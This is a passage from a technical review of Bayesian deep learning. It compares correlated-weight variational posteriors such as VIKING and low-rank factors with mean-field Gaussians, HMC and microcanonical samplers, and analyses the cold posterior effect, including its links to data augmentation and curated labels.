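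The same experiment offers some support for the mean-field family. Herbrich and colleagues also tested the diagonal Laplace approximation, which trains the network with Adam and then puts an independent Gaussian around each weight, with a variance taken from the exact curvature at that point. It had a median of 0.77 over 20 datasets. Their own method also treats the weights as independent Gaussians, but updates them by passing messages through the network instead of following gradients. Both methods gave usable predictions on a problem where IVON usually diverged, so independent Gaussian weights did not prevent usable predictions there.

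## Posteriors with correlated weights in large networks

IVON keeps the weights independent and changes the optimiser. To test the posterior family instead, one can let the weights be correlated, but a large network's full covariance matrix is too big to store. For 21.8 million weights, it would take up about 1,900 terabytes. VIKING, the method of Fadel and colleagues, builds the matrix from two variances instead of storing it. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) writes each weight matrix as a product of two thin ones, which makes its entries correlated. Both methods often beat mean-field baselines, but both comparisons change more than the posterior family.

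### Directions that leave the training predictions unchanged

In the linear regression with two equal inputs, only the sum of the two weights mattered, so moving along one direction in weight space changed no prediction. A large trained network has many directions in which a small step leaves the loss on every training example unchanged. Fadel and colleagues call these directions the kernel and the perpendicular ones the image. Moving along the kernel can still change predictions on new inputs, so a good posterior should be wide in those directions.

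VIKING fits a Gaussian with the covariance

Σ = σ_ker² P + σ_im² (I − P)

where P is the matrix that projects onto the kernel. In the two-weight regression, σ_ker² = 1 and σ_im² = 1/21 reproduce the covariance of the exact posterior, which no mean-field Gaussian can do.

The match is not always exact. In the earlier example with precisions of 21, 5, 1 and 1, the data constrain only the first two directions. VIKING gives the correct variances for the last two, but has to use a single variance of 1/13 for the first two, where the exact variances are 1/21 and 1/5. Gaussians that add a few correlations to independent variances have a similar limitation, as Harvey and colleagues proved for linear regression.

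VIKING's family also doesn't include every mean-field Gaussian, because it has only two variances for the whole network, while a mean-field Gaussian has one per weight. The two families overlap when σ_ker = σ_im, which makes the weights independent with equal variances. The best VIKING posterior could therefore have a lower ELBO than the best mean-field one.

Still, there is a reason to expect a higher ELBO in large networks. VIKING sets the prior variance equal to σ_ker² and learns both together. With k image directions, means μ and ρ = σ_im²/σ_ker², the KL term becomes

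½ [ k (ρ − 1 − log ρ) + ‖μ‖²/σ_ker² ]

The kernel directions add nothing to the first part of the KL term, and k can't exceed the number of training examples. For a network of 272,378 weights trained on 50,000 images, with σ_im a tenth of σ_ker, it is therefore at most about 90,000. Making every weight that much narrower than the prior would raise it to about 490,000, far more than the 115,000 or so that fitting the labels can gain. Correlations could let a network fit its data at T = 1 where independent weights could not, provided the penalty on the means is small.

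### Sampling by projection

To draw a set of weights, VIKING splits random noise into its two parts and scales them separately. For the two-weight model:

1. Draw one Gaussian number per weight, for example (1.2, −0.4).
2. Project onto the kernel, which gives (0.8, −0.8).
3. Subtract this from the original noise to get the image part, (0.4, 0.4).
4. Multiply the parts by σ_ker and σ_im and add them to the means. With variances of 1 and 1/21, the weights move by 0.887 and −0.713, so their sum moves by only about 0.17.

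The second step is the hard one in a large network. Let J be a matrix with one row per training example, containing the gradient of that example's log-likelihood with respect to the weights. The kernel consists of all directions u with Ju = 0, and the projection of the noise ε is

ε_ker = ε − Jᵀ (J Jᵀ)⁻¹ J ε

Conjugate gradients, an iterative method for solving linear equations, needs only products of J with vectors. Standard software can compute these without storing J or Σ.

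An exact projection would need the whole training set for every draw, and the kernel changes whenever the means change. VIKING instead uses one batch at a time. At each step, it replaces a share 1 − γ of the variance of the previous step's projected noise with fresh noise, then projects out the current batch's directions. With γ = 0.5, about 97% of the variance removed for one batch has returned five batches later, unless the later batches share its directions. Draws made during training therefore preserve the fit only on the most recent batches. The published pseudocode computes the image part by subtracting the current kernel noise from the noise at the start of the epoch. Once fresh noise has been added, this difference no longer lies entirely in the image, so the draws don't exactly follow the stated covariance.

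The fresh noise was essential in practice. In a trial on Fashion-MNIST, training without it (γ = 1) reached the highest training accuracy fastest but generalised worse.

Ordinary training needs one backward pass per update, while VIKING needs roughly one for every iteration of the equation solver. Fadel and colleagues used ten iterations per projection and one draw per step, and each batch goes through two projections per epoch. They call the extra computation manageable but report no running times.

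### VIKING against IVON

The main experiments used a LeNet with 44,426 weights for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and a ResNet with 272,378 weights for CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). A ResNet-34 with 21.8 million weights classified Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives accuracy and negative log-likelihood, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Point estimate | IVON | VIKING |
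|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.6% / 0.070 | 98.9% / 0.043 | 99.1% / 0.055 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.3% / 0.410 | 89.7% / 0.335 | 90.0% / 0.332 |
| SVHN | 94.7% / 0.201 | 94.3% / 0.302 | 96.0% / 0.177 |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.4% / 0.536 | 83.5% / 0.817 | 87.7% / 0.407 |
| Imagenette | 85.2% / 0.481 | 87.6% / 0.656 | 88.7% / 0.403 |

VIKING was more accurate than IVON on every dataset and had a better negative log-likelihood on all but MNIST. Other methods sometimes did better. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network with a Gaussian only over its last layer reached 89.4% accuracy with about the same negative log-likelihood as VIKING, and five averaged networks reached 91.9%. VIKING was often better than IVON at recognising unfamiliar images. After training on Fashion-MNIST, its uncertainty separated clothing from handwritten digits with an AUC of 89.8%, compared with 80.1% for IVON.

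The calibration results are hard to use because some of the reported calibration errors are impossible under the usual definition. On MNIST, VIKING was right 99.1% of the time with an average confidence of 99.2%. Under that definition, its calibration error can't exceed 0.017, but the reported value is 0.096. The values for SWAG and the last-layer method are above 0.6 on every dataset, which is also impossible given their accuracy and confidence.

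IVON also did much worse here than in its developers' own experiments. Shen and colleagues reached 92.7% with it on CIFAR-10, using a network of practically the same size, and even their plain SGD network was more accurate than VIKING. Data augmentation might explain part of this difference, but IVON was probably also poorly tuned. On all four smaller datasets, the search selected the highest learning rate, the longest training and the smallest batch size available, so better settings may lie outside the range it covered. It tried 12 combinations of settings for IVON and 72 for VIKING.

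### What else VIKING changed

VIKING differs from IVON in much more than its covariance. It uses Adam, begins with 20 to 100 epochs of ordinary training, and learns the prior variance. It also multiplies the KL term by 10⁻⁵ on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 10⁻⁶ on SVHN and CIFAR-10, and 10⁻⁷ on Imagenette. These factors are the temperatures if the log-likelihood is summed over the training set, as in the ELBO formula. If the code averages it over examples instead, the temperature is about 0.6 on MNIST and 0.05 on CIFAR-10. IVON ran at T = 1 in the tests on the four smaller datasets.

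At such low temperatures, correlations lose most of their advantage in the KL term. On CIFAR-10 at T = 0.05, the penalty for making every weight ten times narrower than the prior falls from 490,000 to about 25,000, low enough that a mean-field Gaussian could also have weights this narrow. With the KL term scaled down so far, VIKING may partly depend on where training starts and how it proceeds, as does the method of Wenger and colleagues, which drops the term altogether.

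Fadel and colleagues tested some parts of the recipe separately. Tuning only the two variances around a trained network worked well, and also training the means with the ELBO improved the results. Both versions use the same posterior family, so the improvement came from the training. *Bayes without Underfitting* (Miani, Roy and Hauberg, 2025) presents an earlier method that also starts from a trained network but puts all the variance in the kernel. For linearised networks, the method guarantees that the Bayesian prediction does not underfit. In the CIFAR-10 comparison it was more accurate than the point estimate (85.5%), but its negative log-likelihood of 2.643 was by far the worst of the methods above. Choosing the right directions was therefore not enough for good predictions.

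The published results don't include an ablation with σ_ker = σ_im and everything else unchanged. This run would only require tying the two numbers together in the code, and would show directly what the correlations add. The standard settings start both standard deviations at 0.135, but the results don't include how far apart they ended. Fadel and colleagues found that IVON had learned nearly equal variances for all weights on CIFAR-10, and took this as a sign of a poor approximation. IVON's posterior was therefore close to the equal-variance case, but it came from a different optimiser, prior and temperature.

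A regression test on ten points from a sine wave has a similar problem. VIKING was suitably uncertain at the edges of the data and beyond them, while IVON's uncertainty was uninformative. But VIKING made its predictions with a linearised network and IVON did not, and linearising can itself improve predictions.

Søren Hauberg, one of VIKING's developers, told a PhD school at the Technical University of Denmark in August 2026 that variational training of this kind works. He also said of his group's methods, "we currently do not recommend our own stuff", and called the problem hard.

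### Distributions over low-rank factors

Toure and Stephens write an m × n weight matrix W as ABᵀ, where A is m × r and B is n × r. They put independent Gaussians on the entries of A and B and fit them with Bayes by Backprop. For a layer with 1,200 inputs, 1,200 outputs and r = 25, this requires 120,000 means and standard deviations, instead of the 2.88 million needed to give each weight its own Gaussian. Two weights in the same row of W share entries of A, so they are usually correlated.

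The resulting posterior is "singular" because it gives zero probability to matrices of rank above r. It can express correlations that a mean-field Gaussian can't, but it excludes nearly all the matrices that a mean-field Gaussian allows. The layer is equivalent to two mean-field layers with r units between them and no activation function, so its correlations arise the same way as those Farquhar and colleagues attribute to depth.

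The main tasks were to predict sentiment in film reviews (SST-2, with a small transformer), deaths in intensive care (MIMIC-III) and air pollution in Beijing. The AUC measures how well the networks' uncertainty identified unfamiliar data, which were news articles for the sentiment task, newborn patients for the intensive care task and another city's data for the pollution task.

| Test | Measure | One ordinary network | Mean-field | Low-rank | Five ordinary networks |
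|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Accuracy | 81.2% | 75.2% | 80.6% | 82.5% |
| SST-2 | Negative log-likelihood | 0.490 | 0.552 | 0.527 | 0.434 |
| SST-2 | AUC | – | 62.2% | 64.0% | 65.7% |
| MIMIC-III | Negative log-likelihood | 0.284 | 0.401 | 0.433 | 0.300 |
| MIMIC-III | AUC | – | 77.0% | 80.2% | 73.8% |
| Beijing | Mean absolute error | 10.79 | 10.55 | 10.63 | 10.45 |
| Beijing | AUC | – | 49.2% | 71.0% | 73.0% |

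The low-rank posterior detected unfamiliar data better than the mean-field one in all three tests, although only the Beijing difference is large compared with the variation between runs. It predicted better on familiar data only in the transformer, and there it still did worse than one ordinary network. With the low-rank posterior, the transformer had 1.5 million trainable parameters instead of 19.8 million and trained in 8 minutes instead of 23. In a controlled benchmark it needed half the memory, but each epoch was only about 9% faster.

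Within each test, both Bayesian networks used Adam and the same KL weight, so this comparison is better controlled than VIKING's. But the networks were initialised differently. In the mean-field transformer, the initial means had a standard deviation of 0.115, nearly twice the usual 0.063 for a layer with 256 inputs and outputs. The low-rank network used a formula designed to match the usual scale. Poor initialisation could therefore explain some of the mean-field transformer's low accuracy.

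The priors also differed, although both networks used the same formula, which gives each entry a variance of about 0.5. In the mean-field network the entries are the weights themselves, but in the low-rank network each weight is a sum of r products of two entries. With r = 15, as on MIMIC-III, the prior variance of a weight is 15 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 3.75. Toure and Stephens also compared ranks by how well the low-rank network detected unfamiliar data, and the mean-field network had no equivalent setting to tune.

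On MNIST, where the two networks also had the same architecture and training schedule, the mean-field network had better accuracy (98.2% against 97.3%), negative log-likelihood and calibration. On Fashion-MNIST, the mean-field network was slightly more accurate, but the low-rank network had a better negative log-likelihood (0.319 against 0.358) and less than half the calibration error. These results come from single runs. None of the tests includes an ordinary network with low-rank weight matrices, so they can't separate the benefit of correlated uncertainty from that of having fewer weights.

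### Adding correlations to a mean-field Gaussian

Tomczak, Swaroop and Turner (2020) ran a cleaner test in *Efficient Low Rank Gaussian Variational Inference for Neural Networks*. They added correlations to a mean-field Gaussian, without removing anything from it, by adding a low-rank term to its covariance matrix. The correlations improved predictions in both small and large networks when all the weights shared a constant variance, but only in small networks when each weight had its own learned variance.

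If missing correlations were the main reason large mean-field networks predict badly, adding them should have helped in both cases. The result instead suggests that learning a separate variance for every weight harms a large network in a way that a few correlations can't undo. The overpruning that Trippe and Turner describe is a possible cause, because it depends on the variances of unused weights returning to the prior. VIKING doesn't learn separate variances either, so its good results could come partly from learning fewer variances, not only from its correlations.

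## Sampling the posterior instead of fitting a Gaussian

A fitted Gaussian can predict badly because the Gaussian family is too simple, because the optimiser found a poor fit, or because the posterior itself predicts badly. A sampler draws weight settings directly from the posterior, so there is no family to choose and no ELBO to maximise. If the draws are accurate, averaging their predictions shows how well the true posterior predicts. In 2020 Wenzel and colleagues found that the posterior at T = 1 predicted worse than a single network trained with SGD, but a year later another group found that it predicted better on similar networks. Data augmentation explains most of the disagreement on images, but probably not all.

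### Hamiltonian and stochastic-gradient sampling

HMC treats the weights w as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape. The height at w is U(w) = −log p(D | w) − log p(w), so the posterior density is higher where the landscape is lower. HMC draws each new sample in three steps.

1. Push the particle: draw a random momentum for every weight from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Simulate its path: alternate many small changes to the momenta, which need the gradient of U over the whole training set, with small changes to the weights.
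3. Accept or reject the end point: compute the energy H = U + ½‖m‖² at both ends of the path, where m is the momentum. If H has fallen, accept the new weights. If it has risen, accept them with probability exp(H_start − H_end), and otherwise repeat the old ones.

An exact simulation would keep H constant, but a finite step size introduces error, which the third step corrects. If this error raises H by 0.3, HMC accepts the new weights 74% of the time. The unknown p(D) only adds a constant to U, so HMC can run without it. With enough samples HMC is exact, so works such as *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) use it as the reference for judging approximations that take less compute.

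Most samplers for large networks estimate the gradient from small batches and leave out the third step. The one that Wenzel and colleagues used has this basic form, with step size h and friction γ:

m ← (1 − hγ) m − h ĝ + √(2γhT) ε

w ← w + h m

Here ĝ is the batch estimate of the gradient of U, and ε is fresh Gaussian noise. The temperature T sets how much noise the sampler adds. At T = 0 it adds none, and the update is SGD with momentum.

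With these shortcuts, the batches add noise and nothing corrects for a step size that is too large. Both errors tend to spread the samples too widely, as if the temperature were higher than its stated value. *Controlled Langevin Dynamics for Sampling of Feedforward Neural Networks Trained with Minibatches* (2026) addresses the batch noise by estimating it in each component of the gradient.

### The discovery of the cold posterior effect

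Wenzel and colleagues studied a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with batch normalisation and randomly flipped and cropped training images. They also studied a CNN-LSTM that classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, using 20,000 reviews and no augmentation. Every weight had a Gaussian prior with variance 1. On CIFAR-10, they ran the sampler for 1,500 epochs and averaged the predictions of 27 networks sampled during the run.

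At T = 1 this average did worse than one network trained with SGD, which had an accuracy of 92.2%. Accuracy and negative log-likelihood both improved clearly at temperatures below 0.1. The average still beat the single network at T = 0.0001. For the film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at T = 1. They list four earlier papers that sampled deep networks at temperatures below 1, two of which did so at first because of a mistake in the code.

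An inaccurate sampler could have produced the effect, so they ran several checks. In a correct simulation, the variance of every momentum equals the temperature, wherever the weights are. They tested this for 132 groups of weights in the ResNet, where about one group should fall outside its 99% range by chance. Two groups did when they regularly shrank the step size and rescaled the momenta. Without these measures, 51 groups had variances above their ranges. This test can detect excess noise, but it can't show whether the sampler has visited all the important regions, because the correct distribution of the momenta is the same in every region.

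They also compared their sampler with HMC on networks of one to three layers with ten units each. The 100 training points came from a network drawn from the prior, so T = 1 should be best, and it was with both samplers. They then varied the batch size of the ResNet sampler from 32 to 256. A temperature below 1 was best at every size, and the smallest batches, whose gradients are the noisiest, gave the best negative log-likelihood. These checks make a gross sampling error unlikely, but the networks in the HMC comparison were thousands of times smaller than the ResNet.

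### Suspecting the likelihood and the prior

Batch normalisation and data augmentation both break the usual form of the likelihood. Batch normalisation rescales each image's internal values using the other images in its batch, so the likelihood no longer splits into a separate term for each image. With augmentation, training averages the log-likelihood over altered copies of each image. Suppose a network gives the true label a probability of 0.9 on an image and 0.1 on its mirror image. The average of the two probabilities is 0.5, whose logarithm is −0.69, but the average of their logarithms is −1.20. Augmented training therefore penalises a network more when its predictions differ between copies, even if their average is the same.

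Wenzel and colleagues removed both techniques and replaced batch normalisation with filter response normalisation, which treats each image separately. Accuracy was then 87.8% at T = 0.0193 and 87.1% at T = 1, with standard errors of about 0.15 points, and the negative log-likelihood was 0.39 at both temperatures. They called this result "slightly inconclusive" and relied on the film reviews, where the likelihood was already clean.

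They suspected the prior more strongly. Most networks drawn from it assign nearly all the CIFAR-10 images to the same few classes, which is an unreasonable belief to start from. But the cold posterior effect remained when they changed the prior's variance to values from 0.001 to 10, and when they scaled the variance to each layer's size. In simple networks without shortcut connections, the best temperature fell as the networks became deeper or wider.

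Sampling might also have destroyed a useful bias that comes from SGD's initialisation and updates. To test this, they trained a ResNet with SGD, ran the sampler for 500 epochs and then returned to SGD. The network recovered its original accuracy, so SGD could still find a good solution from where sampling had left it.

Wenzel and colleagues also rejected a proposed defence of tempering. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* had described a tempered posterior as the ordinary posterior for a different likelihood, p(y | x, w)^(1/T). But these values don't add up to 1. At T = 1/2, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.49 and 0.09, which leaves 0.42 unassigned. Dividing by the total fixes this but changes the posterior, because the total depends on the weights. One could instead assign the missing 0.42 to an extra outcome that never occurs, but they considered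 that "entirely non-Bayesian". Aitchison's theory, covered in the next section, gives such an outcome a meaning.

### HMC on modern networks

An early response, the blog post *How good is the Bayes posterior for prediction really?* (2020), discussed how good the posterior is "especially when it is inaccurate or bogus". A more accurate sampler is the best way to find out. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran full-batch HMC on a ResNet-20 and the CNN-LSTM, using 512 of Google's specialised processors. They used the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and the film reviews, all without augmentation.

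They chose the length of each simulated path using the prior's standard deviation, α. If the posterior were a round Gaussian with the same standard deviation, the particle would oscillate with a period of 2πα. After a quarter of a period, πα/2, its position would depend only on its random starting momentum, so the new sample would be independent of the previous one. For CIFAR-10 they used a prior variance of 1/5, so α is 0.447 and the path length is 0.702. With steps of 0.00001, each sample needed about 70,000 gradients, each over all 40,960 training images, and took about an hour.

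They ran three separate sequences of samples, called chains. They discarded the first 50 samples of each chain and kept 240 from each, for 720 in all. In total, this took over 60 million passes through the data, compared with 500 for their SGD network. They did not intend HMC to be a practical method.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at T = 1. The third column shows how often each method chose the same label as HMC; for HMC itself, it shows how often one chain agreed with the other two. The last column shows average accuracy on test images with 16 kinds of distortion, such as noise and blur.

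| Method | Accuracy | Same label as HMC | Accuracy, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 70.9% |
| One SGD network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% |
| 50 SGD networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% |
| Mean-field Gaussian | 86.5% | 88.8% | 75.4% |
| Stochastic-gradient Langevin | 89.3% | 91.5% | 78.8% |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC, cyclical steps | 89.6% | 92.7% | 76.4% |
| Same, with rescaling | 87.5% | 91.0% | 73.4% |

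HMC had the best accuracy and log-likelihood on all three datasets, beating 50 averaged SGD networks. SGD had the worst calibration error on the image datasets, and the other methods had similar errors. HMC also usually had the best log-likelihood on five small regression problems.

The posterior at T = 1 can therefore predict well, so the mean-field Gaussian's deficit of about three points came from the variational family, the optimiser or both, not from the model. The mean-field Gaussian was still better than one SGD network. Izmailov and colleagues started it from a trained network, with small variances, and like IVON, it may have stopped well short of the highest ELBO.

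The HMC samples also show how much a mean-field Gaussian leaves out. For most weights, the standard deviation across samples was close to that of the prior, yet the samples together predicted very well. A Gaussian with the same spread for each weight but no correlations would be almost the same as the prior and predict little better than chance, so most of what the network has learned must be in how its weights vary together. This applies to the whole region that HMC explored. Around a single peak, the posterior could be narrower and its weights closer to independent, as Farquhar and colleagues argue.

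### Temperature with and without augmentation

Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on the film reviews at six temperatures from 0.03 to 10, with one chain of 40 samples at each, but did not vary the temperature on CIFAR-10. On the film reviews, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood, while lower temperatures gave slightly better calibration. This contradicts Wenzel and colleagues' earlier result on the same network and dataset. Izmailov and colleagues also reran the original sampler with its default settings at T = 1 and got 85.5% accuracy, compared with the 81% that Wenzel and colleagues had reported. At least on this task, much of the original effect seems to have come from how Wenzel and colleagues ran the sampler.

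On CIFAR-10 they did reproduce the effect with the original code, then switched data augmentation and batch normalisation on and off. Each table cell gives accuracy and negative log-likelihood.

| Normalisation | Augmentation | T = 1 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% / 0.376 | 91.1% / 0.282 |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.5% / 0.434 | 89.6% / 0.317 |
| Batch | No | 86.9% / 0.401 | 85.2% / 0.479 |
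| Filter response | No | 84.3% / 0.471 | 80.8% / 0.574 |

Cooling improved accuracy by about four points with data augmentation but made the predictions worse without it, regardless of the type of normalisation. Izmailov and colleagues concluded that the cold posterior effect is largely an artefact of data augmentation.

The table also supports another reading, that augmentation greatly improved the cold posterior without harming the ordinary one. It raised accuracy by 5.9 and 8.8 points at T = 0.1, but changed it by only 0.5 and 1.2 points at T = 1. The best result in the table still comes from a cold posterior.

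The size of the effect remains somewhat uncertain. These figures come from a single chain per setting and only two temperatures. In the last row, cooling to T = 0.1 lowers accuracy by 3.5 points, but Wenzel and colleagues found that cooling to T = 0.0193 raised it by 0.7 points in what should be nearly the same experiment. Their accuracy at T = 1 was also almost three points higher. The two groups disagree on whether the effect disappears without augmentation or only becomes much weaker.

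### Which difference matters

The two CIFAR-10 experiments differed in much more than augmentation.

| Factor | Wenzel and colleagues | Izmailov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Batches of 128 images | All images |
| Accept or reject step | No | Yes |
| Augmentation | Flips and crops | None |
| Normalisation | Batch | Filter response |
| Activation | ReLU | Swish, a smooth version of ReLU |
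| Prior variance | 1 | 1/5 |
| Training images | 50,000 | 40,960 |
| Temperatures | 0.0001 to 1 | 1 |

The prior's variance is unlikely to cause the cold posterior effect. Wenzel and colleagues, who used data augmentation, saw the effect at every variance they tried. Izmailov and colleagues found that HMC at T = 1 beat SGD at every variance they tried without augmentation. The test with the original code rules out normalisation as the main cause.

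In the CIFAR-10 comparison with HMC, the version of the sampler with rescaling, modelled on that of Wenzel and colleagues, was 2.2 points less accurate than HMC at T = 1. The version without rescaling was as accurate as HMC and agreed with it more often. Part of the poor result at T = 1 may therefore have been sampling error. But cooling should improve an overheated sampler with or without data augmentation, and without augmentation it made this one worse.

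That leaves augmentation as the main cause of the cold posterior effect on images, though neither study ran HMC with augmentation. Random changes to the images would make U random, but HMC's accept-or-reject step needs exact values of U. An accurate sampler might therefore show a smaller effect with augmentation than the original sampler did.

The choice of baseline also affects how good the ordinary posterior looks. HMC's 89.6% accuracy is far above the 83.4% of SGD without data augmentation, but below the 92.2% of SGD with it. The two SGD networks differed, and the second had more training images. But most practitioners would use augmentation, and for them these results don't show that a Bayesian network at T = 1 outperforms ordinary training.

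### Distorted images

HMC's weakest results were on distorted images, where its accuracy of 70.9% was no better than that of a single SGD network and about eight points below that of the best sampler. Compared with plain Langevin sampling, stochastic-gradient HMC with cyclical steps agreed with HMC more often and was less robust. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that good performance on distorted images may be a sign that a Bayesian method approximates the posterior poorly.

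They tested this with a small network on MNIST, adding noise to the test digits. At one noise level, an SGD network classified almost 60% of the digits correctly, while a single HMC sample classified only about 20% correctly. The individual samples fit the training data less well than an SGD solution does. Averaging the samples' predictions makes up for this on clean images, but not on noisy ones. At T = 0.001, HMC was about as robust as SGD. So even with an accurate sampler and no augmentation, a colder posterior can predict better when the test data differ from the training data.

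HMC was better than the averaged SGD networks at recognising unfamiliar images. It separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers with an AUC of 88.1%, compared with 85.3% for the SGD networks. Methods designed for this task reached 96.7% and 99.1%.

### How far HMC can serve as a reference

A chain that gets stuck in one region gives a misleading picture of the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues checked for this with a statistic called R-hat, which compares the variance of the pooled chains to the average variance within each chain. A value near 1 means the chains cover the same range. When R-hat is below 1.1, pooling the chains increases the variance by less than about 10%.

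R-hat was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on the CIFAR-10 test set and 98% of those on the film review test set. For the weights, most R-hat values were small but some were very large, so the chains were sampling different parts of weight space.

Poor mixing over the weights doesn't necessarily harm the predictions, because many of the posterior's peaks are equivalent. Agreement between the chains' predictions is a more useful measure of HMC's precision. On CIFAR-10, one chain chose the same label as the other two for 94.0% of the images, so agreement above that level is little evidence that another method matches HMC more closely. SGD agreed with HMC on 85.5% of the images and the mean-field Gaussian on 88.8%, which is low enough to show real differences. Two stochastic-gradient samplers reached 91.5% and 92.7%, and the gap between them is harder to interpret. The chains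 agreed on only 86.0% of distorted images, so HMC is a less precise reference there.

R-hat also can't detect a region that no chain has reached. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that such a region could hold most of the posterior, and that no test can rule this out. Still, the evidence for using HMC as a reference is much stronger than the evidence for using any of the fitted Gaussians. HMC's predictions were nearly the same from different starting points, and they improved with longer paths, which make successive samples less alike.

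### Microcanonical samplers

Since then, researchers have tried to get similar results with far less computation. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, train several networks normally, then start a chain from each. Their sampler, MILE, moves through weight space at constant speed, and the gradient changes only its direction. An exact simulation would conserve energy, so MILE sets the step size based on how much the energy drifts and omits the accept or reject step. Each chain takes 60,000 full-batch steps.

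MILE targets the posterior at T = 1 with a prior variance of 1. On six regression problems, using networks with two hidden layers of 16 units, it had a better log-likelihood than the average of the networks it started from. It also matched or beat a similar method based on a self-tuning form of HMC, and was eight or nine times faster on the largest datasets. For a LeNet with about 62,000 weights on Fashion-MNIST, MILE had an accuracy of 92.5% and a negative log-likelihood of 0.216, compared with 91.8% and 0.227 for the averaged networks. The gains on film reviews were uneven. In one small text network, a single chain had 75.4% accuracy, below the 77.9% of a single ordinary network.

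Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, adapted the method to small batches. They proved that batch noise leaves the sampled distribution unchanged in the limit of small steps if it is equally strong in every direction, but otherwise distorts it. Their sampler, pSMILE, therefore rescales the weights to even out the noise.

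Their regression tests used the same network, prior and temperature throughout, so the results show how much the sampler matters. On the energy dataset, full-batch MILE had a log-likelihood of 2.20. With the same number of passes through the data, an early version of pSMILE reached 2.02, but stochastic-gradient HMC reached only 1.06. A poor result at T = 1 can therefore come from the sampler alone.

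The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights on CIFAR-10. Every method combined eight networks or chains.

| Method | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged ordinary networks | 90.0% | 0.303 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC | 91.0% | 0.291 |
| Cyclical Langevin | 91.4% | 0.258 |
| pSMILE | 91.4% | 0.260 |

All the samplers improved on the averaged networks, and pSMILE did about as well as cyclical Langevin sampling, an older method. A single ordinary network had an accuracy of 85.4%, which suggests there was no data augmentation. IVON reached 87.4% on its own but had a negative log-likelihood of 1.62, far worse than in its developers' tests, so its default settings probably didn't suit this network.

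The chains for the ResNet-18 were probably too short to reach the posterior at T = 1, so these results may not show how well it performs. With a prior variance of 1, and most weights spread about as widely as under the prior, a typical posterior draw of the 11.2 million weights lies about 3,350 units from zero. Ordinary trained networks of this kind have weights of a few hundredths, which puts them about 100 units from zero. The version of the sampler without rescaling took 15,000 steps of 0.015. Unless its step size grew, it could travel at most 225 units, so its samples must have stayed close to the trained networks, as they would at a much lower temperature. The limit doesn't apply exactly to pSMILE, because its rescaling changes the distances.

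The results therefore support averaging over weights near several good solutions more than they support the ordinary posterior of a large network. The evidence from the small regression networks is stronger because their full-batch chains had far fewer weights to explore. The main comparisons for both microcanonical samplers kept the temperature fixed, so they can't show whether lowering it would have helped further.

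Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, are more confident. They argue that sampling now takes about as much computation as optimisation and should replace fitted approximations, and that augmentation and the choice of likelihood account for much of the cold posterior effect. Both worked on the microcanonical samplers, but they also collect results from other groups. In one, a sampler gave an image network with 73 million weights a negative log-likelihood of 0.31, compared with 0.56 from averaging the weights along the training path. In another, sampling helped a language model detect unfamiliar text but slightly worsened its predictions of English.

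Other recent work still uses low temperatures or finds that they help. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) applies pSMILE and stochastic-gradient HMC to networks that predict missing entries in tables, and sets the temperature separately for each method. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports that lower temperatures gave clearly better scores in Bayesian Q-learning, where a program learns to play simple video games by estimating each action's future reward. Image augmentation isn't a standard part of Q-learning, so augmentation is unlikely to be the only cause of the cold posterior effect. In November 2026, Cheng and colleagues still described the effect as common.

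## Cold posteriors traced to labels, augmentation and priors

When an accurate sampler predicts better at a low temperature, a variational family can't be the cause. Researchers have proposed three other causes. The labels may be cleaner than the likelihood assumes, augmented images may enter the likelihood with the wrong weight, or the usual Gaussian prior may be a poor fit for neural networks. Any of these would also make a variational network predict better at a low temperature, even with a perfect variational family and optimiser. So a benefit from shrinking the KL term is not, on its own, evidence against mean-field Gaussians.

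### Images on which several people agreed

Aitchison starts from how people build image datasets. ImageNet includes only photographs that several labellers agreed on, and CIFAR-10's labellers were told to leave out doubtful images. In Aitchison's simplified model, S people label each image independently, and the image enters the dataset only if they all choose the same label. If a network predicts that each person chooses that label with probability p, the probability that all S people choose it is p^S. A tempered posterior uses p^(1/T), which equals p^S when T = 1/S.

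Suppose that S = 5, there are two classes, and one setting of the weights gives an image's label a probability of 0.9 while another gives it 0.6. A label from one person favours the first setting by a factor of 1.5. If five people agreed on the label, the probabilities are 0.9⁵ = 0.59 and 0.6⁵ = 0.078, and the factor is 7.6. The ordinary likelihood counts only one of the five labels, and a temperature of 1/5 raises it to the fifth power, which counts all five.

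When the likelihood is tempered, some probability goes missing. Wenzel and colleagues could assign it only to an outcome that never occurs, but in Aitchison's model it is the probability that the labellers disagree, which is 0.41 under the first setting and 0.91 under the second. Images that labellers disagree on do exist, but the makers of the dataset discarded them. Rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to one would be wrong here, because it ignores the evidence from the labellers' agreement that the boundary between the classes probably doesn't run close to this image. It would turn 0.59 and 0.078 into 0.99998 and 0.88, reducing the evidence for the first setting to a factor of only 1.13.

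The match with T = 1/S is only approximate, because a complete likelihood would need a term for the discarded images, which nobody has. In simulations with data from a known model, the best temperature fell roughly as 1/S, but only when the disputed images were missing from both the training and test sets. When Aitchison put those images back into the test set and scored them with the full likelihood, the best temperature stayed near 1. On this account, a cold posterior helps partly because the test images are easy.

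### Extra labels and noisy labels

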